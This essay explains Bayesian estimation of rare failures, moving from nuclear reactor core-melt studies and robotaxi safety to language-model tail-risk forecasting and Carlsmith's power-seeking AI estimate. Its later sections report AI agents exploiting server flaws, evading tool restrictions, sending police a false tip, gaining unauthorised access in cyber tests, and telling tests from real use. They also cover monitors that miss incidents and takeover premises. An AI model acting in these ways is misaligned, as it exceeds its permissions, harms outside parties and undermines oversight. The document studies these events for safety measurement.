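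The review also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as WASH-1400 had concluded. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. It damaged many supposedly separate systems at once, though the operators improvised and shut the reactors down safely.

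Lewis and colleagues still thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, dissented in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the probability of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience alone. This is a serious objection, because WASH-1400 had claimed a probability far below that limit.

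The industry disputed the review. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) compared the study's estimate with the record of commercial and US Navy reactors, and concluded that the study's median was too low by at most a factor of four. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimated that the mean was most likely 12 times too high, but it supported Lewis's criticism that the error bars were too small, and put the factor at 13.

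In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

The accident restored the method's reputation. WASH-1400 had concluded that small leaks and operators' errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. It hadn't predicted the exact sequence of events and, as the NRC's 2016 history of the subject points out, had analysed a different make of reactor. But predicting the kind of accident correctly is only weak evidence that the predicted frequency was correct, because the probabilities could all be ten times too low even if the list of dangers is right.

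Later evidence did cast doubt on WASH-1400's core-melt frequency. On the Lewis group's recommendation, the NRC began a programme to estimate risk from near misses. Reviewers screened about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and picked out 169 "precursors", events that could have formed part of a path to severe core damage. They then used event trees to estimate how likely each had been to lead to such damage. *Board Notification* (Purple, 1982) gave the NRC's licensing boards the resulting estimate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's rate for core melts.

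Purple added that this was a contractor's estimate, which the NRC had not adopted, and that changes already ordered should remove about 85% of the risk. Sattison (2004) reports in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the same method gave only 0.16 per 1,000 for 1980 and 1981. Precursors were about as frequent as before but less serious, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems and added protection. Two years without a meltdown is too short a record to establish so low a rate, so this figure also depends on the event trees.

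### How far one accident should move an estimate

Precursor studies use a great deal of engineering detail. A simpler calculation shows what the accident count can do on its own. Let λ be the rate of accidents per reactor-year, and assume it is constant. A convenient prior for λ is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ)

and whose mean is a/b, as if a accidents had happened in b years. A large b makes the prior hard to shift. If λ were known, the probability of k accidents in T years would follow the Poisson distribution:

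(λT)^k × exp(−λT) / k!

Bayes' rule multiplies the two. Leaving out factors that don't contain λ, the product is

λ^(a+k−1) × exp(−(b+T)λ)

which is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. The new estimate of the rate is therefore

(a + k) / (b + T)

One assessor might start from WASH-1400's figure, with a = 1 and b = 20,000, and another from one accident in 500 years, with a = 1 and b = 500.

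| Evidence | Starting from 1 in 20,000 | Starting from 1 in 500 | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 500 | 40 |
| 1 accident in 500 reactor-years | 1 in 10,250 | 1 in 500 | 20.5 |
| 5 accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 6,667 | 1 in 3,417 | 1.95 |

The middle row is close to the American position just after Three Mile Island. One accident doubled the optimist's estimate and left the pessimist's unchanged, because the pessimist had expected one accident in 500 reactor-years. This record was still fairly strong evidence for the pessimist's starting rate over the optimist's. Exactly one accident in 500 reactor-years has a probability of 37% if the rate is one in 500 and 2.4% if it is one in 20,000, a likelihood ratio of 15. The optimist's estimate moved only a little because the optimist's prior also allowed for rates in between, and the accident mostly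 shifted belief towards those.

The number of accidents has no effect on the ratio between the two assessors' estimates. Both assessors have a = 1, so a + k is the same for both and cancels out, leaving (20,000 + T)/(500 + T). An accident raises both estimates by the same factor, and the ratio moves towards 1 only as operating time T increases.

The last row roughly matches the world's record today. Power reactors have accumulated a little over 20,000 reactor-years, and the usual list of severe accidents includes five melted cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. But a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima melts, and the Poisson formula assumes that accidents are independent, so there is a case for counting three accidents instead of five. Including partial melts could instead raise the count from five to eight, by adding Fermi 1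 in Michigan in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980.

The first assessor's estimate is one in 10,000 with three accidents and one in 4,444 with eight. These differ by a factor of 2.25, slightly more than the factor of 1.95 that still separates the two assessors' estimates. After 20,000 reactor-years, the definition of an accident therefore affects the estimate at least as much as the choice of prior.

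The calculation also pools Soviet, Japanese and American reactors built over several decades, as if they shared one accident rate. The NRC warned against this in 1975. It said nobody should multiply its figure by 1,000 to estimate the risk from the 1,000 reactors then imagined for 2000, because later reactors would differ from the ones it had studied.

### Three hundredths of a meltdown

Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, tried to combine WASH-1400, its critics' views and the operating record in one calculation. They treated the study as the opinion of an expert who might be wrong. After considering the critics, they judged that the study's most probable value for the core-melt rate, 15 per million reactor-years, was most likely too low by a factor of ten. Their prior came from 310 American reactor-years without a core melt, in which they counted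 the Browns Ferry fire as 0.03 of a melt.

The most probable rate in their posterior was 18 per million reactor-years, almost back to WASH-1400's original value. Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, asked how so little operating experience could cancel a tenfold correction. The corrected expert opinion carried the same weight as a record of one core melt in 6,667 reactor-years. Adding 0.03 melts in 310 reactor-years should have left the estimate almost unchanged, at 148 per million.

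The shape of the prior caused this. Apostolakis and Mosleh had chosen a gamma distribution with a = 0.12 and b = 120. A record of k melts in T years contributes a factor of λ^k × exp(−λT), while this prior contributes λ^(−0.88) × exp(−120λ). So although the prior's mean of one in 1,000 looks cautious, it acts like a record of *minus* 0.88 melts in 120 reactor-years, and it nearly cancelled the single melt that represented the expert opinion.

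Apostolakis and Mosleh (1980), in *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"*, accepted that they had given too much weight to very low rates. They also set the two posteriors side by side:

| Core melts per million reactor-years | Apostolakis and Mosleh | Their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable value | 18 | 140 |
| Median | 120 | 240 |
| Mean | 170 | 290 |
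| 95th percentile | 500 | 680 |

The most probable values differ by a factor of eight, but the means differ by a factor of only 1.7, and the mean and the upper end matter more for a decision about risk. Reporting only the most probable values would have made a modest disagreement look large. Apostolakis and Mosleh said that they should have published several posteriors from the start. They could also fairly claim that writing down every judgement had worked, because it let a critic find the one that caused the trouble.

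Martz (1979), in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, complained instead that expert opinion belongs in the prior and data in the likelihood, and that Apostolakis and Mosleh had swapped the two. Swapping them doesn't change the answer, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and the likelihood. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method..."*, also denied that the data were as objective as Martz supposed, using the example of the system that shuts a reactor down in an emergency. From the same operating experience, the NRC had counted one failure in 7,908 trials, while one reading by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute gave no failures in 114,332 tests.

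The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, appeared in 1990 and covered five plants. Where an uncertainty was large, important to the risk, and not settled by accepted data, the NRC asked panels of experts for probability distributions. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) describes the procedure. The organisers chose experts with differing views and trained them in stating probabilities and avoiding common biases. The experts prepared their own analyses and discussed them with one another, and specialists then interviewed them for their probabilities. The organisers combined the answers and returned them to the panel for review. The procedure responded to earlier criticism and kept the experts' disagreement in the result as uncertainty.

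NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of NUREG-1150 that compares the plants, reports that the 95th percentile of each plant's core-damage rate was between ten and a hundred times the 5th. Two of the plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, were the ones that WASH-1400 had analysed. Their new medians were lower than the old ones, but the new and old ranges overlapped considerably.

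At Surry, analysts had discovered that the seals on the coolant pumps could fail, which raised the expected frequency of small leaks tenfold. But the owners had meanwhile connected the emergency water supplies of the plant's two reactors, which more than offset the added risk. Even an accurate estimate from 1975 would have been out of date by 1990.

The study advised caution about any core-damage rate below 10 per million reactor-years, because the events left out of the analysis might be more likely than that. At Surry, for example, failures inside the plant gave a mean of 41 cases of core damage per million reactor-years, but one of the study's two earthquake models gave 190. If that model is right, an analysis that left out earthquakes would have missed most of the risk.

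### The rule of three

Driverless cars offer a cleaner test of what experience can show, because they accumulate exposure quickly and a crash is easier to define than a core melt. With no failures in an exposure of T, a statistician can ask how high the rate could be before the clean record became surprising. The probability of no failures is exp(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

λT = −ln(0.05) = 2.996

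so the upper limit on the rate is about 3/T. This is the "rule of three". After 200 reactor-years without a core melt, the limit was 3/200, or one melt in 67 reactor-years. WASH-1400's estimate was 300 times lower, and all of that difference had to come from engineering analysis. This is the gap that worried von Hippel.

The rule means that any rate above 3/T would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. This differs from saying that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/T, but the two statements coincide for someone whose prior treats all rates as equally plausible, which is the gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 0. People with other priors get other limits from the same record, as they did with the 10,000 clean trials.

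*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a RAND report, applied the rule to cars. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would therefore have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

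Measuring the death rate would take much longer than bounding it. The relative standard error of a count of n deaths is roughly 1/√n, so an estimate accurate to within 20%, again with 95% confidence, needs (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, has now covered about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. According to that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

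The evidence on injuries is strong. Kalra and Paddock put the national rate at 77 injuries per 100 million miles, which would mean about 208 over Waymo's distance. This is only a rough guide, because Waymo used its own benchmark and counted crashes instead of injured people. An 82% reduction would leave about 37. Given a count of 37, the true average could plausibly be anywhere between 26 and 51, and even 51 would be a 75% reduction. Updating any reasonable prior on this record would leave little probability that the cars injure people as often as human drivers do. The remaining doubts are about the comparison, since Waymo analysed its own cars and somebody had to decide which human drivers were comparable.

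Deaths are far rarer. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in about 2.9 deaths over 270 million miles. If Waymo's cars were 82% safer for deaths too, the expected number would be 0.5. Zero deaths would favour the safer rate by 11 to 1, and one death would favour it by only 2 to 1. Two would favour the human rate by almost 3 to 1. The conclusion can therefore depend on how an analyst classifies one or two crashes, such as one in which a speeding driver hits a stationary driverless car and dies. The national rate is also a doubtful benchmark, since it includes fast rural roads where taxis rarely go.

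A car with 82% fewer injuries may also have about 82% fewer deaths, because many of the same mistakes cause both. But the reduction in deaths could be smaller, because fatal crashes tend to happen at higher speeds and in stranger circumstances, and a system could be excellent at avoiding ordinary collisions while handling some rare situation very badly.

Events in the autumn of 2026 support this. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued its city service. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On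 The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that one had no fix yet.

None of this changes the injury count, so an analysis confined to injuries would miss it. The NRC would have called such events precursors. They matter because no number of miles on city streets shows how the cars handle closed freeways. They also cast doubt on whether the cars fail independently. A thousand human drivers who meet a confusing closure will make various mistakes, but a thousand cars with the same software may all make the same one. Because of such common-cause failures, a fleet's miles can provide less evidence of safety than the same number of miles driven by separate people. Each recall that changes the software also makes the old record less relevant.

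### The worst prior an assessor will allow

Every calculation so far has needed a complete prior, with a probability for every possible rate, which few assessors could defend. An engineer may be willing to say "I am 90% sure that this car meets its safety target" but have no view on how to divide the remaining 10%. Apostolakis and Mosleh went wrong by filling in the rest with a convenient formula.

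The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had long been sceptical of claims that testing could demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and his colleagues developed a method now known as conservative Bayesian inference. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues (2011) ask an assessor to state only a few prior beliefs, then use the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable answer. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and others later applied the approach to driverless cars.

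Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and specifies no other prior beliefs about it. The car then drives 275 million miles without a death. How confident should the assessor now be that the car is no deadlier than a human driver?

The worst prior makes the clean record as unhelpful as possible. It puts the whole 90% at exactly a tenth of the human rate, the highest rate the statement allows, where a clean record is least likely. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where the car is unacceptable but a clean record is still as likely as it can be. Human drivers would expect 3 deaths over this distance, so the two likelihoods are exp(−0.3) and exp(−3), and the posterior confidence is

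0.9 × exp(−0.3) / (0.9 × exp(−0.3) + 0.1 × exp(−3)) = 99.3%

Every prior consistent with the assessor's statement gives at least this value. Two people who accept the 90% can therefore agree on that minimum even if they disagree about everything else, which is useful to a regulator who has to satisfy both.

Suppose one person dies in those 275 million miles, where human drivers would have had three deaths. Most people would call this a good record, but the worst-case confidence falls from 90% to zero. This is because the assessor's statement allows a prior that puts the 90% on a death rate of exactly zero, which a single death rules out.

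Zhao and his co-authors avoid this by having the assessor also state a lower limit, a rate that no car could beat. With the limit at a thousandth of the human rate, the worst-case confidence after one death is 15%. Under the prior that produces this figure, a good car is almost perfect, so any death suggests a bad one. A prior that put the 90% at a tenth of the human rate would give 93% on the same evidence.

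Critics can fairly object that such results are too pessimistic to use. A regulator who required high worst-case confidence would have to reject a car whose recorded death rate was a third of the human rate. The worst prior also doesn't represent anyone's opinion. Under it, a good car had a tenth of the human death rate before the death and a thousandth afterward, and no one updating by Bayes' rule could make that change.

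The usual remedy is to get the assessor to commit to more prior assumptions. If the assessor assumes that no car could have less than a fiftieth of the human death rate, the worst-case confidence after one death rises from 15% to 77%. The answer then depends heavily on a claim about how safe a car could be, which 275 million miles of driving can do little to test.

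## Estimating rare failures of language models from tests

A language model is much quicker to test than a car, since a developer can send it thousands of queries in a day. But users may send it a billion queries a day after release, so the tests cover only a tiny share of its eventual use. Suppose 1,000 test queries produce no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean three million dangerous answers a day. A million queries without a dangerous answer would lower that limit to 3,000 a day. To do better, evaluators have to learn more from each query than whether one answer was dangerous.

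### How likely a query is to go wrong

A language model's answers are partly random, so the same query may get 9,999 refusals and one set of harmful instructions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that an answer to it shows a particular behaviour. This distinguishes a query that produces the behaviour once in a thousand attempts from one that produces it once in a billion, even if neither has produced it yet.

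If n users' queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and each gets one answer, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. They also forecast the worst-query risk, which is the largest of the n probabilities, and the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold such as one half. Much of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Testing 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of the worst-query risk for a sample of that size, but a developer needs to know the risk for a million queries.

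Extreme-value theory deals with this kind of problem. One of its main theorems says that, under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, after converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

If ψ(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, a Gumbel tail implies that for large n

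log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

The method fits this straight line's parameters, a and b, to the ten highest scores in the test set, extends the line to the number of queries expected in use, and converts the result back into a probability. Along the line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds:

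| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the second measurement were about a third as large, the last row would be 1 in 340.

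The reason for choosing a Gumbel tail is fairly weak. Jones and colleagues compare drawing more queries to doing more optimisation in training, where a model's errors fall predictably as developers use more computing power. This analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, and the tests can't show whether the line bends beyond the test data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried the method on the company's models. They used a version of Claude without safety training to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most experiments, they measured the probability that a model would answer with one fixed harmful sentence, or with a keyword from it, because they could calculate this without generating thousands of answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results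 for much larger sets drawn from the same pool.

For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Converting their average errors into factors gives:

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50 | 250 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 330 |

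The bell curve did badly because ordinary queries, which make up most of the data, determine its shape. The extreme-value method was clearly better, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 50. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been very far off. Some error is unavoidable, because the worst query in a particular set of 90,000 depends partly on chance. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This difference matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

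Testing for a fixed sentence is a poor way to measure harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the keyword. The average error in forecasts of worst-query risk fell to a factor of about 1.5, partly because the probabilities were larger. But only 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

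Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model to set it up for a particular job. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On questions where no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, the worst-query forecast was off by 14 percentage points on average, only a little better than the bell-curve forecast, which was off by 18.

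These forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far. But when they used their forecasts to choose between models for automated attacks, the method tended to overestimate, and the bias grew with the length of the forecast. Overestimates are the safer kind of error, but the growing bias is a reason to doubt the line at six orders of magnitude.

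### Measuring harm more directly

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) directly estimate how often a model's answers are harmful, instead of using the fixed sentence. They first show that one answer per query isn't enough. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

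Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matched the brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it on small open models answering single questions.

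They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability was 5 in a trillion. Another model reworded the request in 25 ways, and the worst version had an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher. A developer who tested only the original wording would have underestimated the risk by that factor.

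Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid weights by breaking a rare event into stages that are each less rare. If one prompt in ten gets an unusually long answer, and one in ten of those gets an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is one in a hundred. Their method repeats this with stricter and stricter thresholds, generating new prompts close to the worst ones found so far. They tested it on answers that ran on too long or repeated themselves, which waste computing power but are mostly harmless. Their estimates varied substantially with the artificial distribution of prompts they used, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

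### When tests and use are not exchangeable

Using any of these methods to forecast failures in real use requires assuming that test cases and deployment cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would leave the probability of every pattern of failures unchanged. Knowing whether a case came from testing or deployment would then not help predict whether it will fail. The calculations for 10,000 clean trials relied on the same assumption. Jones and colleagues guaranteed exchangeability in their experiments by drawing both sets of cases from one pool, and Angell and colleagues did so by splitting their reworded queries at random, but it is not guaranteed when deployment cases come from real users.

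Users adapt to the model by repeating queries and sharing wordings that elicit harmful answers. If a query's elicitation probability is one in 10,000, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If a shared wording grows from one in a million queries to one in a thousand, it produces a thousand times as many harmful answers, even though the model hasn't changed.

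Tasks also get longer. A failure rate of one in 100,000 per step would give about a 1% chance of failure in a task of 1,000 steps, if every step were like the ones in the test. But an agent deep into a task works with files it has changed and mistakes it has already made, and a test of single answers doesn't cover those conditions.

Models can also often tell tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests and 5.4% of those from real conversations.

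Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make tests more like actual use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, then compared the forecast with what happened. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

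The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and little came from changes in what users asked for. Without the environment differences, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. For ordinary chat, the assumption of exchangeability can be roughly right if testers use recent conversations and reproduce the model's tools accurately.

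The main forecasts did not cover business customers or OpenAI's coding agent. The method also cannot reliably find very rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Extreme-value forecasts could in principle start from these realistic simulated conversations. That would partly solve the exchangeability problem, but the extrapolation would still be uncertain.

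### Incidents without a denominator

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models working on real websites exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

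In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its instructions prohibited several actions, such as logging in or making purchases, but "did not rule out form submissions". Someone writing test cases by hand would probably not think of a police tip form.

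Turning such incidents into a rate requires at least three numbers:

rate = events found / (exposure × share of events that monitoring catches)

The events need a fixed definition, such as "submits false information to a public authority". The exposure has to include only the runs in which the model could have done this, counted separately for each model and type of task. Suppose a model sends a false report in one of every million runs on random webpages. If only one page in 10,000 has a suitable form, the model sends a false report in one of every 100 runs where it could.

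Some of these numbers are not public, and others may not exist. Anthropic describes its cases as those identified "to date", and nobody knows how many events monitoring has missed. The report covers evaluations and internal use, so it doesn't give the number of events or the exposure for customers' use.

Even published counts can be hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of them, or one per 47,000 transcripts. A later scan of 481 million found all four and no others as serious, or one per 120 million. Neither figure is the hazard rate, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably came from models with no chance to break into anything, and the first scan had missed some transcripts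 in which models had internet access.

It helps to separate how often a dangerous situation arises from how often the model then does harm. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. These figures apply only once a model is in that situation. The four incidents all came from tests by one outside partner, whose mistakes had left the models connected to the internet, so they are closer to one failure with a common cause than to four independent accidents. Nothing in Anthropic's audits before release had pointed to behaviour this serious.

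The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides a clearer count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. With a uniform prior, this gives an expected rate of 22%, with a 95% range of roughly 12% to 35%. But the institute had told the model to hack a simulated network, deliberately given it internet access, and run it without its usual cyber safeguards, so these runs can't be treated as a sample of ordinary use. Even under these test conditions, the range assumes that the 43 runs were independent.

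### Combining different kinds of evidence

A developer may have evidence from test runs, incident reports, findings about a model's internal activity and the record of earlier models. The developer can combine this evidence using Bayes' rule if it can estimate how probable each piece would be under competing hypotheses. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent does serious unauthorised harm in either one run in 5,000 or one run in a million.

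The record of earlier models can supply the prior. If one in five comparable models had the higher rate, the prior odds that the new model has it are 1 to 4. The new model then completes 5,000 test runs without an incident. The probability of this is 37% under the higher rate and over 99% under the lower, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.37. Next, someone reports an incident in use, which we assume has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the higher rate. Finally, researchers find internal activity associated with concealment, with a ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by the three ratios gives 0.25 × 0.37 × 5 × 3, or about 1.4, which is a 58% probability that the model has the higher rate.

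The multiplication is wrong if the researchers found that activity by studying the same incident. The factor for the finding should then be how many times more probable it is under the higher rate, *given that the incident has already happened*. If that factor is only 1.2, the incident and the finding together give a factor of 6 instead of 15, and the probability drops to 36%.

In Anthropic's study of one Mythos 5 run, researchers read the model's reasoning, reran parts of the task with altered evidence, and examined its internal activity. Agreement between these methods would strengthen a conclusion about that run, but it would add little to an estimate of how often such runs occur. Monitors can also share a model's errors. One missed the incident because it read Mythos 5's reasoning and concluded from it that the environment was simulated.

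Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, calculate the size of the error in a simple case. Suppose K scores all follow bell curves with the same spread, and every pair has correlation ρ. Treating the scores as independent multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by

1 + (K − 1)ρ

With 20 scores and a correlation of 0.3, this is 6.7. Evidence that seems to favour a claim by 10,000 to 1 then favours it by only about 4 to 1. The 20 scores provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and adding more scores with the same correlation could never raise that number above 3.3. Treating the scores as independent exaggerates evidence of safety just as much as evidence of danger.

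Vazhentsev and colleagues' system estimates whether an agent has completed a task, using signs of uncertainty in the model's answers and feedback from its tools, such as failed software tests. It learns from past runs how common each signal is among successes and failures. Across 15 test environments, versions of the method were the best on average at ranking runs by likely success. Such a ranking helps decide which runs a person should check, but a method can rank runs well even if its probabilities are inaccurate. The method also needs examples of both successes and failures, and for the worst hazards there may be no failures to learn from. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that even their more elaborate version can't fully correct for correlation among the signals.

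Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a more ambitious system that would keep updating its estimate of risk while an AI system runs. They define risk as the expected amount of harm and divide it approximately into three parts:

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

The system can't observe these parts directly. It predicts how the AI will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimate of which part caused any mismatch. It treats the state of the interaction as changing quickly and the three risks as changing slowly, so that one odd event needn't be treated as a lasting problem. Each part has a risk budget, and the system would adjust the use of data, hardware or models to stay within it.

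This is a reasonable way to organise a changing estimate, and a developer can use the priors for each part to include knowledge from audits and earlier systems. Banerjee and Raju support the proposal with theorems and an illustrative example. The theorems hold under stated assumptions, and data are needed to check whether a deployed system satisfies those assumptions. Someone also has to specify the scale of harm and the acceptable budgets.

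Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal how much each part contributes. This matters for the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which depended on a faulty internet setting as well as on the model's recklessness. A faulty setting doesn't clearly belong to data, hardware or model. CENTRY allows for extra parts, such as the deployment context, but its basic version would have to attribute the whole risk to those three.

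## Combining many people's numbers: Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

AI systems have never permanently taken power from humanity, so test results and incident reports can't supply a rate for it. People instead estimate its probability by dividing the event into steps and judging how likely each step is. Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Dozens of people have since assigned their own probabilities to the steps in the report. They disagree about AI and about how to combine the results.

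### Six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He argues that they would often have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. If people lost control of systems with the wrong objectives, this could cause an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

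The argument for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 has six premises. Carlsmith gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the six probabilities. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises, and the table shows their medians next to his numbers.

| Premise | 2021 report | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
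|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
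| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith thought 5.1% was slightly too low, since a takeover might not fit all six premises, and would have added a percentage point or two. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. He had already called the estimate unstable. Low guesses for the premises gave about 1% and high guesses about 40%, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind.

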